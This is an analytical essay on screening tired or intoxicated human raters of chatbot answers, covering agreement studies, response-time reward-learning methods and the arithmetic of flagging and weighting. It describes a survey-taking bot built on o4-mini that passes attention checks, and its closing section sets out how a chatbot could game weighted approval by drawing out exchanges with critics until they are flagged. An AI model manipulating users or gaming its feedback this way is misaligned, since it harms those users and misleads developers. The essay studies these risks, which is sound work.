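Paid annotators can work for weeks on the same task, so fatigue should be easier to study in them than in chatbot users. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labelled 3,565 posts in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the seventh. The study also tested whether working speed could explain the fall.

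A time cut-off would not have caught the fall in agreement between the annotators. They sped up from about 20 seconds per post in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but they sped up most while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the posts they agreed about as on those they disagreed about.

Agreement depended much more on when the annotators worked. It was 98 for posts that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 65 for posts they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that university deadlines spread the work out in later batches. A simpler explanation for the 98 may be that the three annotators sat together and discussed the 901 posts they labelled at almost the same moment. If so, the early agreement was artificially high, and the decline is weaker evidence of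 fatigue than it appears.

Screening annotators by agreement is also less reliable if they share the same working conditions. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much statistical information as 48 independent annotators. If a long shift changes everyone's judgments in the same direction, the annotators will still agree with one another, and a colleague who has just arrived may look unreliable. Goldammer and colleagues similarly warn that screens comparing people with the rest of the sample can flag careful respondents if careless ones set the norm.

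Developers who train on existing preference data usually can't correct for annotator fatigue. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets often include timestamps but usually contain no direct measure of the annotator's state and no record of workload or breaks. They propose using timestamps to estimate how long an annotator had been working. Developers could then test whether judgments drift during a session, though changes in the prompts or instructions could also cause drift.

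### How often people disagree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, gives an example of screening in current AI research. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer used stored information about the participant. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgments, or about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. They don't say how many they removed for each reason, so the 16% can't be used to estimate how many people were careless, let alone impaired.

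Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of them (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen pairs of answers that differed substantially, so the disagreements can't be explained as arbitrary choices between near-identical texts.

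Some of the other 24 comparisons may not have been reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" and the researchers counted a change from a preference to a tie as a disagreement. If all 24 were reversals by people with a stable preference and a constant chance of error, the error rate would be about 20%, well within the 5% to 38% range that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes as realistic for human annotators.

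Nothing suggests that these ten people were impaired on either day. If 68% is typical, a company that repeated five comparisons with each user and flagged anyone who changed an answer would flag about 85% of users. It could instead look for people who are less consistent than usual, but it would need about 140 repeated comparisons to reliably detect a rise in someone's error rate from 20% to 30%. Participants in the memory study received only 15 pairs each.

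Some of the disagreements may also reflect changed circumstances rather than mistakes. Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs for which people had stated a strong preference. This avoids guessing anyone's state, but it leaves out people with mild preferences, who may be just as sober and attentive as the rest.

### Software that imitates careful people

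Any screen based on behaviour gives people a reason to fake that behaviour. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys while posing as a person. It used o4-mini, an OpenAI model now well behind the best available, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

Westwood gave the program a new invented identity for each survey, including an age, an income and a level of education. The program kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. It paused as if reading each question, for a time that depended on the invented person's education. It also moved the mouse like a person and typed one key at a time, with plausible mistakes and corrections. It could therefore pass checks for speed and contradictions as well as attention.

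The 99.8% applies to attention checks, so it doesn't measure how well the typing would get past a detector of drunkenness or fatigue. Still, a program that controls the timing of every key press can produce any hold and flight times its designer chooses. With a recording of someone typing while sober, it could probably reproduce their baseline.

Such programs do not yet seem to be common in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by the survey company Prolific, whose detection tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but these were so poor that the researchers suspected older, simpler bots. Westwood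 pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool.

ResearchDMR argues in a letter about Westwood's study that passing one survey is much easier than going unnoticed on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. A chatbot company also has account histories, which could reveal a sudden switch from a person to a program, but they would be less useful if a program had run the account from the start.

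Ordinary quality checks could make the problem worse. In the Prolific study, AI chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all measures of data quality, its lead author told Retraction Watch. A company that gave more weight to attentive and consistent raters would therefore give the most weight to chatbots. It might also reject real people who write poorly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman describes finding that apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and were filling in surveys for money.

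## Reward-learning experiments that use response time

Some researchers who train reward models treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference and a slow one as a sign that the options were close, whereas survey researchers discard very fast answers because they look careless. The reward-training methods could give a tired person's answers less weight without anyone trying to detect tiredness.

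### The drift-diffusion model

Most of these methods rest on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. The total evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly as it drifts towards the better option at an average rate v. The person picks the better option if the total reaches +a first, and the worse one if it reaches −a first. The drift rate v is larger when one option is much better than the other. The boundary a is larger for more cautious people, because they wait for more evidence.

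Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here, for fluctuations of a standard size:

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score difference of 2av, so the drift-diffusion model makes the usual prediction about choices and also predicts response time. The unit of time is arbitrary.

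| Drift v | Boundary a | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Halving the drift and halving the boundary reduce accuracy equally, but the person with the low boundary answers four times as fast as the person with the low drift. Response time can therefore distinguish haste from slow thinking, which choices alone cannot do. The person in the last row accumulates evidence at half the normal speed and compensates by being twice as cautious. This person takes four times as long as the person in the first row but is just as accurate, so a developer who discounted the answer for being slow would lose a good judgment.

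The response time a computer records includes reading the options and pressing a button, as well as deciding. Psychologists call the time spent on reading and pressing non-decision time. When someone chooses between two long chatbot answers, it may be most of the total.

### Close calls and low alertness

*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes a model in which the drift, v, is a difference in value multiplied by a scaling parameter. A model in which v is the difference in utility between two answers multiplied by the person's alertness has the same form. The paper's scaling parameter need not represent alertness, but if tiredness slows the gathering of evidence, the effect would appear in that parameter.

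An alert person comparing two answers that differ by 1 has a drift of 1. The drift falls to 0.5 if the answers differ by only 0.5, or if they differ by 1 and the person is half as alert. In both cases the person picks the better answer 73% of the time and takes 0.92 time units on average. The full distribution of response times is also the same, because it depends only on the drift v and on a. No number of answers to the same question would show whether the person found the answers similar or was less alert.

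One slow answer is weak evidence even that the drift has fallen. Halving the drift from 1 raises the mean decision time by 0.16, but decision times at a drift of 1 have a standard deviation of 0.58. A developer who knew a person's normal times exactly would need about 95 comparisons like these to detect the halving from times alone, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching it.

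Questions with known answers would help, especially easy ones, because the developer knows that the options are far apart. If an alert person has a drift of 3 on such questions, halving their alertness raises the mean decision time from 0.33 to 0.60. Fewer than ten questions would usually reveal the change, assuming reading time is constant or known. A personal baseline would also help if the person had judged the same pairs when sober and rested. But the comparison assumes that the person's tastes haven't changed, and the alcohol experiments give reason to doubt that. A vigilance test avoids questions of taste, but it interrupts the user.

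All of these estimate the person's state around the time of the rating. A developer would still have to assume that the same state slowed the rating itself.

### Learning scores from choices and times

Sawarni and colleagues want response times for a different reason. When a preference is strong, choices give little information about its strength. With a boundary of 1, a person picks the better option 99.8% of the time at a drift of 3 and 99.97% at a drift of 4. Distinguishing the two drifts would take roughly 2,000 choices but only about 26 response times, which average 0.33 at the lower drift and 0.25 at the higher.

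Their method starts from a simple identity. When the boundary is 1,

v = (average choice)/(average time)

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. At a drift of 1, for example, the average choice is 0.76 and so is the average time. Reward models rarely see the same pair many times, so the average time for each pair has to come from a second model, and any mistake in that model carries over into the scores. If its estimate is 10% too high, the score difference comes out 9% too low.

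To prevent this, Sawarni and colleagues first make a rough estimate of the score difference, r₀, usually from choices alone. They then choose the final score difference r to minimise the average of:

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Y is the choice, T is the recorded decision time and t is the estimated average time. The middle term corrects each choice for the difference between T and t. As a result, the error in r is roughly the product of the errors in r₀ and t. If r₀ is 20% too high and t is 10% too high, r is off by less than 2%.

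Sawarni and colleagues prove that for simple reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. In one set of simulations with 2,000 comparisons, their method reduced the mean squared error of the scores by about 30% to 50%, depending on the boundary. It reduced regret, the utility lost by picking the wrong option, by only 14% to 20%, because better estimates of preference strength often don't change which option scores highest.

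The researchers also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated images, and again found lower error and regret. They used the dataset's images but simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model's scores as the true preferences. The experiment shows that the method works when people behave exactly as it assumes, but does not test whether they do.

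### Ranking answers by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, assume only that a person's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same person's slower ones, and don't use a formula linking time to preference strength. Their method sorts comparisons into groups, such as those by one annotator on texts of similar length, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster comparisons in each group.

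For example, suppose an annotator makes two choices, and the current reward model scores the chosen answer higher in both, by 2 points and 1 point. The model assigns a probability of 49% to the ranking in which the 2-point choice was faster, and 22% to the reverse. The rest covers cases in which the annotator prefers the other answer in at least one pair. If the 1-point choice was faster, training pushes the two margins towards each other. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

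In simulations, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Each test used at most 50 training comparisons, and the gain depended on how reliable the response times were. When Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices and times with the drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times. When they shuffled the times to remove any information, ResponseRank's accuracy fell to 67.2%, well below Bradley–Terry's.

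The simulated annotators also worked at different speeds. Fitting one formula to everyone's times did worse than ignoring the times, and so did ranking everyone's times together. Like the walking and typing detectors, ResponseRank needed to compare each person with themselves.

Response times did not improve the reward model in the experiment with real annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judging each pair. They scored the trained reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of how well such models recognise good answers. Bradley–Terry scored 52.6%. ResponseRank scored 47.2% with response times and 47.7% with random rankings, so the times were no more useful than random numbers. Ranking the pairs by how strongly the four annotators agreed raised the score to 55.6%, which suggests that the problem was the response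 times rather than the ranking method.

Nobody knows the true strength of each preference, so the researchers used agreement among annotators as a proxy. Among a typical annotator's choices, response time had a correlation of only −0.08 with agreement. If both are normally distributed, the faster of two choices would have the higher agreement about 53% of the time. Response time correlated much more strongly with the length of the texts, at 0.47.

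Part of the problem may be that the recorded time covered more than the choice between answers. The MultiPref annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and explained their choices. Agreement between annotators is also an imperfect proxy for strength of preference, since a person can feel strongly about something that divides other people. Kaufmann and colleagues reasonably suggest trying datasets with simpler instructions. But response times from ordinary chatbot use are at least as noisy, because a user who takes a minute to click thumbs-up may have spent it reading, cooking or talking to someone else.

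### People with different preferences

The methods so far train one reward model as if everyone had the same preferences. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to find the average preference of people who disagree, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

Suppose two in three people mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of 1, and the rest strongly prefer answer B, with a drift of −3. The average drift is −0.33, so B provides more utility on average. But about 59% of choices are for A, so a reward model trained only on choices would rank A first no matter how much data it had. Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't fix this, because it still gives A a positive score.

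Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice separately by its response time, and prove that only one smooth weighting recovers the average drift. With a boundary of 1, their formula gives these weights:

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

A choice that takes 2 units of time counts about 1/260 as much as one that takes 0.5. The method therefore already discounts slow feedback severely, although its purpose is to measure strength of preference.

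The boundary is unknown in practice, so the researchers estimate it from the fastest responses. People who need little evidence sometimes answer almost at once, which cautious people very rarely do.

A test with real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller sum of money immediately and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The researchers estimated each participant's trade-off between money and delay from that person's own choices and averaged the results. They then tried to recover this average from samples of up to 5,000 choices, without knowing who had made each one. The estimate that also used response times reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. This reduced the angle between the estimate and the average from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6.

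This is better evidence than a simulation because the choices and times came from people. It is also a favourable case, since the options were two numbers that take a moment to read and both methods came close to the target.

### What happens if some annotators are impaired

None of these experiments included annotators known to be impaired. The papers do discuss differences in caution, speed and reading time, and their formulas allow some further predictions.

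Suppose that everyone has a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1 when alert, but half the answers come from people whose low alertness halves their drift. Choices alone would give an estimated drift of 0.71. By the formulas, the method of Sawarni and colleagues would give 0.73 and that of Echenique and colleagues 0.75. Adding response times barely changes the estimate because all three methods treat low alertness as weak preference.

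If tired people rate the same mix of questions as everyone else, their ratings may do little harm, because all the score differences shrink together and the ranking of answers stays the same. But if people ask about relationships mostly at night, when they are tired, and about spreadsheets mostly at work, the reward model will give too little weight to the quality of relationship advice.

A related method, from *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), would have a similar problem. The paper proves that a reward model cannot adapt to every new type of person from choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle. The method assumes that annotators of one type share the same preferences, and it fixes the boundary for everyone, so the model would treat a tired person as a different type of person who cares less about everything.

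Differences in caution cause more trouble. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time, and prove that their estimate of the boundary then moves towards that of the least cautious people. They call this "not harmless" and recommend estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as people doing the same type of task. Impairment is rarely recorded, so developers could not group people by it.

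The paper's weighting formula implies that the distortion could be severe, though the paper does not calculate its size. Suppose that most raters have a boundary of 1, a few hurried or drunk raters have a boundary of 0.5, and all have a drift of 1. With enough data, the method would use a boundary of 0.5 for everyone. It would still estimate the hasty raters' drift correctly, but it would estimate the careful raters' drift at only about 0.12. Each careful rater would have about an eighth of the influence of a hasty one.

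Slow reading or clumsy fingers add non-decision time, which can also reduce a person's influence. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the assumed non-decision time have little effect on their method. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but leave delays that vary between people to future work. If a person with Parkinson's disease decides in 0.5 units of time and takes another 0.5 to press the button, an uncorrected weight falls from 1.0 to 0.16, even though the person's judgment may be as good as anyone's.

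A steady slowdown affects ResponseRank less than carelessness does, because the method uses only the order of response times within a group. If a tired annotator takes 30% longer over everything in a session, and the developer ranks each session separately, the order doesn't change. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the MultiPref annotators together, the model predicted new choices less well than with random rankings. They suggest that some annotators may have been both fast and careless, so the method treated their worst answers as their strongest preferences. Their other explanation is that long texts take longer to judge.

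No method based on speed corrects a preference that has reversed. In the earlier example of the angry email, the person favoured the calm reply by 0.5 points when sober and the angry one by 1 point when drunk. If alcohol also halved the person's alertness, the drunken drift towards the angry reply would be 0.5, the same strength as the sober drift towards the calm one. If the boundary stayed the same, the two choices would take equally long on average, and Echenique and colleagues' method would give them equal weight.

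## Calculating the effect of detection errors on learned preferences

A developer who discounts feedback from impaired users must rely on flags, some of which are wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how much these errors can change what a model learns. The inputs are illustrative except where they come from a study, because nobody has measured them for chatbot users.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose 2% of ratings come from impaired people, and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 ratings, 20 come from impaired people, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. In total it flags 116 ratings (11.6% of all ratings), and only 18 of those 116 (15.5%) come from impaired people.

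| Ratings from impaired people | Ratings flagged | Flagged ratings from impaired people | Unflagged ratings from impaired people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| 2% | 11.6% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 2.7% |

An accuracy of 90% is optimistic for a short chat message. If 2% of ratings come from impaired people, the detector that Acien and colleagues tested on 150 keystrokes would flag 28% of all ratings, and only 5% of the flagged ratings would come from impaired people.

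### How often people give feedback while impaired

The closest evidence comes from *High in the Cloud* (Hone, Almog and colleagues, 2024), a survey of recent alcohol and cannabis use among 790 Americans aged 18 to 34 who take paid surveys on Prolific. Sixty-one (7.7%) reported using one or both in the previous three hours, but only six (0.8%) had drunk alcohol, most of them just one or two drinks. Everyone took the survey between mid-morning and early evening, so the figures may be too low for late-night chatbot users.

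Rates are much higher among regular users. Almog, Hone and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalistic Substance Use Before/During MTurk Research Participation*, recruited people who regularly used alcohol, cannabis, cigarettes or opioids. In 35.7% of 527 survey sessions, the participant had used a substance within the previous three hours or during the survey. Most had only smoked cigarettes; 5.1% had used alcohol and 11.6% cannabis. Recent use is also not the same as impairment. In the first session, recent users took 11% longer than the others but were about as likely to fail a data-quality check. (The researchers had already excluded nine people who failed two or more.)

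Sleepiness is more common than intoxication. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Problematic Respondent Behaviors* (Necka, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2016), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk reported being sleepy for an average of 12.2% of the time they spent on studies, and under the influence of alcohol or other drugs for 3.8%. Students at the University of Chicago reported being sleepy for 32% of the time.

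So 0.5% is a plausible base rate for daytime drunkenness, and 20% for ordinary sleepiness. None of these studies measured severe tiredness.

### How much weight a flagged rating deserves

Suppose one of two answers is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a rater picks the wrong one with probability e. A vote for answer A is (1 − e)/e times as likely if A is better than if B is. With independent votes, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The best way to combine the votes is to give each one the weight

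w = ln((1 − e)/e)

and choose the answer with the larger total. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out this rule and its assumptions. The votes must be yes-or-no judgments with independent errors, and someone must know the error rates.

Suppose impaired people choose wrongly 30% of the time and others 10%. If ratings are weighted by the log-odds of a correct choice, the weights are 0.85 and 2.20, so a rating known to come from an impaired person should get about 39% of the weight of any other. A flag is much weaker evidence of impairment: if 15.5% of flagged ratings come from impaired people, flagged ratings are wrong 13.1% of the time on average and should get about 86% of the weight of unflagged ones. This relative weight is 96% if the base rate of impairment is 0.5%, and 54% if it is 20%.

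Even a fairly inaccurate judge can improve a group's decisions. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Letting one of the best members decide gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a simple majority vote does so 87.7% of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker members decide the answer when the two better ones disagree.

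The same thing happens if one of three raters is known to be impaired. If the two unimpaired raters agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, the impaired rater breaks the tie and is right 70% of the time. The group is right 93.6% of the time, compared with 90% if the developer drops the impaired rater and breaks ties by coin toss. Giving the impaired rater the 39% weight doesn't change the result, since any two raters can still outvote the third.

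Most chatbot ratings are the only rating of their pair, so there is no vote to weight. The reward model has to combine evidence from similar pairs, and the formula is only a rough guide to how much each should count. Another option is to correct the training objective for the known rate of errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model:

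corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice)/(1 − 2ε)

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and ε is the chance that the recorded choice is reversed. On average, the formula gives the same loss that correct labels would have produced. For a flagged rating with an error rate of 13.1%, it takes 1.18 times the loss for the recorded choice and subtracts 0.18 times the loss for the opposite one. At an error rate of 30%, the multipliers are 1.75 and 0.75. Noisier ratings get larger multipliers, which removes the bias but makes training more sensitive to individual ratings. The formula fails at 50% because the labels then contain no information.

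### Random errors

If 2% of ratings come from impaired people who are wrong 30% of the time instead of 10%, the overall share of wrong ratings rises from 10% to 10.4%. Reward models can tolerate much larger increases. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% of labels reduced the models' accuracy in predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16% halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for one model, and it took about 33% to do the same for a larger model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted scored about as well on two benchmarks as one trained without added noise.

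Other work has found much greater damage. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a result by Gao, Alon and Metzler that 10% more flipped preferences can reduce a trained model's win rate by 30%. Win rate measures the finished chatbot rather than the reward model, which may explain part of the difference. If the damage is proportional, an extra 0.4 points of error would still reduce the win rate by only about 1.2%. Random mistakes by impaired people are therefore a weak reason to build a detector when the base rate is 2%.

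### A shared shift and wrongful exclusion

More data does not average out a shift in ratings that goes in one direction. Suppose impairment raises the chance that a person approves of a certain kind of answer by 20 percentage points. If 2% of ratings come from impaired people, average approval is 0.4 points too high. Dropping all flagged ratings cuts impaired people's share of the remaining ratings to about 0.2% and removes about 0.35 points of the bias.

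But dropping flagged ratings also removes some unimpaired people, who may not be typical. Suppose a tenth of unimpaired raters are wrongly flagged, and their approval rate for this kind of answer is 5 points lower than that of other unimpaired raters. Dropping them raises average approval by about 0.5 points, which brings the total bias to 0.54 points, compared with 0.4 if every rating is kept. If their approval rate is 5 points higher instead, the result is about 0.45 points too low, which is still slightly worse than keeping every rating.

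| Ratings from impaired people | Bias if the developer keeps every rating | Bias if the developer drops flagged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 2% | 0.4 points | 0.54 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 1 point |

Dropping flagged ratings helps a great deal when impairment is common but can do harm when it is rare. At a base rate of 2%, dropping them does more harm than good if the approval rate of wrongly flagged people is more than about 3.5 points below that of other unimpaired people. Real differences can be larger. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, average harm ratings shifted by about 13 points out of 100, although these were not approval rates.

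*Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in graded ratings and found that benchmark scores barely changed. If all raters become equally more generous towards every answer, the ranking can stay the same. Impairment causes a problem when it makes raters favour one kind of answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) created this type of bias by swapping labels according to length, so that shorter answers looked better. Its training method gives less weight to comparisons that small changes in the model could easily reverse. The method outperformed other noise-resistant methods on both random and length-based swaps, without any information about the raters.

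A shared shift also violates the weighting formula's assumption that errors are independent. Ten people who prefer the angry email because they are drunk provide much less evidence than ten independent judges. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose errors are related, finding the best decision rule within each group, and weighting each group as one voter. In an extreme example, one of three voters is always wrong but nobody knows which, so a unanimous vote is certain to be wrong.

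### Groups that lose influence

A detector may work worse for some people than for others. Suppose its specificity is 90% for nine-tenths of the population but 70% for the other tenth, perhaps because they are older and type slowly. If the developer drops flagged ratings, this smaller group's share of the remaining data falls from 10% to about 8%.

A change of that size matters when opinion is closely divided. If 90% of the group and 46% of everyone else prefer answer A, then A has 50.4% support overall. Dropping the flagged ratings lowers that to 49.5%, and B becomes the majority choice. If the developer instead gave flagged ratings about 88% of full weight, the weight calculated from the formula for this population, the group would have 9.8% of the total influence.

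Dropping ratings can also reduce how much a model learns about certain topics. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that conversations about travel were most common during commuting hours, while those about religion were more common late at night. A detector that flags mostly late-night users would therefore remove more feedback on religion than on travel.

Repeated testing helps only if the errors vary from one test to the next. Suppose 2% of people are impaired and stay impaired through three sessions, the detector wrongly flags 10% of unimpaired people in each session, and a developer discounts a person's ratings only after all three sessions are flagged. If the false flags occur at random each time, only 0.1% of unimpaired people get three, and 94% of the people flagged three times are impaired. If the detector flags the same unimpaired people every time because of how they type, only 13%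 of the people flagged three times are impaired, even though three flags look more convincing than one.

A personal baseline would correct for steady habits, but it would not help someone whose arthritis is worse on some days than others, or who shares a computer with a faster typist.

Careless-response screens provide some evidence that flags follow lasting traits. *Careless Responding in Online Studies Is Associated With Alcohol Use* (Jones, Gillespie and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 13 online studies with 12,237 participants, heavier drinkers had 2.2 to 3.6 times the odds of being classed as careless, depending on how heavy drinking was defined. Younger people were also more likely to be classed as careless. The drinking questionnaire covers usual habits, so the result does not show that anyone was drunk at the time. The association with drinking may also be inflated, because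 a person who clicks at random on this questionnaire would average about 20 points out of 40, enough to count as probably dependent on alcohol. Jones and colleagues warn that removing careless responders can make a study's results less representative.

Temporary states can also recur in the same people. Of the 79 people in Almog and colleagues' study who had used a substance around the first session and returned for the second, 72% had also used one around the second session, compared with 16% of the other returning participants. Recent users in the first session were also younger and poorer, and fewer had a bachelor's degree or higher (26%, compared with 59% of the others). Even with a perfect detector, excluding recent users would therefore remove many of the same people each time and reduce the influence of people without degrees.

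### Estimating reliability from the ratings themselves

Developers could skip the detector and use the ratings themselves to estimate who makes mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, where observers may disagree and nobody knows the true answer. A typical version first treats the majority answer to each question as probably right. It uses those answers to estimate how often each person makes each type of mistake, then re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable people. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

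Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this approach to chatbot comparisons. They estimated how likely each annotator was to answer "A", "B" or "tie" for each of the three possible true answers. They removed the comparisons they judged most likely to be ties, and gave the rest more weight when reliable annotators agreed. With their standard settings and equally reliable annotators, a comparison that split 3–2 counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one.

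With DPO on the MultiPref data, this raised one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. A second model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, though it improved slightly on another benchmark. Removing the comparisons that annotators said they were least confident about raised the first model's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain.

These gains may not have come from identifying unreliable people. The method classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple voting, so much of the benefit may come from removing close calls. It also improved most results on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all ratings in the same position in the list as coming from one person.

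The approach would be hard to use with ordinary chatbot feedback, because it needs several people to judge the same pair. Huang and colleagues also found that most of the lowest reliability scores belonged to annotators who had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. A chatbot company could easily misjudge occasional users as unreliable for the same reason.

If enough people rated the same pairs, a developer could treat each person's flagged and unflagged ratings as coming from two different annotators and compare how often each disagreed with the consensus, instead of assuming error rates of 30% and 10%. But a rating that disagrees with the consensus is not always an error. For questions without a correct answer, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining "correct" as what the majority of an infinitely large group would choose. Under that definition, a careful person with unusual tastes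 makes many mistakes, while a shift shared by most raters doesn't count as a mistake.

### Asking again, or asking the person

A developer could also ask for the rating again when the person is likely to have recovered. The table compares the options when 2% of ratings come from impaired people, impairment shifts the approval rate by 20 points, and wrongly flagged people approve 5 points less often than other unimpaired people. The calculation assumes that people who answer a second time have the same opinions as those who don't.

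| What the developer does | Bias in average approval |
|---|---|
| Keeps every rating | 0.40 points |
| Gives flagged ratings 86% weight | 0.42 points |
| Drops flagged ratings | 0.54 points |
| Asks again after a flag, and everyone answers | 0.04 points |
| Asks again after a flag, half answer, and the other ratings stay | 0.22 points |
| Drops ratings from people who say they were impaired, if 30% of them admit it | 0.28 points |

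The 86% weight was derived for random errors, so it barely corrects a shared shift. But it avoids most of the harm caused by dropping people.

Asking again works best in this example because wrongly flagged people keep their influence. The developer would have to repeat 116 questions per 1,000 ratings to reach 18 impaired people, which would annoy some users. A changed answer also wouldn't prove that the original was a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items across sessions to find answers that don't reflect a real opinion, but they accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a genuine, weak preference for it. Asking the next day also wouldn't help if the question was whether an answer helped the person fall asleep.

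Asking people whether they are impaired is easier than detecting it, but many may not admit it. Mechanical Turk workers surveyed by Necka and colleagues reported spending 3.8% of study time under the influence, while a separate group estimated 12.7% for the average worker. If the higher figure were right, workers would be reporting only about 30% of the time they spent under the influence. That figure may be too high, though, because the survey accepted only workers with good records and asked them about workers in general.

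An admission is still better evidence than a flag if few sober people claim to be drunk. If 30% of impaired people and 0.1% of others say they are impaired, 86% of those who say so are right. Paying people only for sober ratings would give them a reason to lie, so a developer would do better to pay for ratings whether or not people say they are impaired.

The developer could also let people decide for themselves later whether their ratings should count. Hone and colleagues describe a similar practice in field research, where intoxicated participants give provisional consent and can have their data destroyed in the following days. Their own consent form told participants they could change their minds, and nobody withdrew. A chatbot company could message users the next morning, show them the previous night's ratings and offer to delete any of them.

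## Theory and training experiments on AI influence over which feedback counts

The calculations so far assumed that the AI has no effect on who gets flagged. But people type, pause and grow tired while talking to the same chatbot they are rating, so its behaviour can affect whether the detector flags them. If a company trains the chatbot to increase weighted approval, the training may also teach the chatbot to influence the weights.

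### How flags on critics raise approval

Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a chatbot and 40 disapprove. The chatbot draws out its exchanges with the 40 critics, perhaps by asking them to retype or clarify things, until the detector flags half of their reports. The company gives each flagged report a weight of 0.2. The approvals still count as 60, but the disapprovals now count as 20 + 20 × 0.2 = 24. Measured approval rises to 60/84, or 71%, although no answer has improved. To reach 71% with better answers, the chatbot would have had to win over 11 of the critics.

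Long exchanges would annoy people, but most users could become dissatisfied before the chatbot's measured approval declined. If the detector keeps flagging half of the critics, measured approval stays at 60% or more until true approval falls below about 47%.

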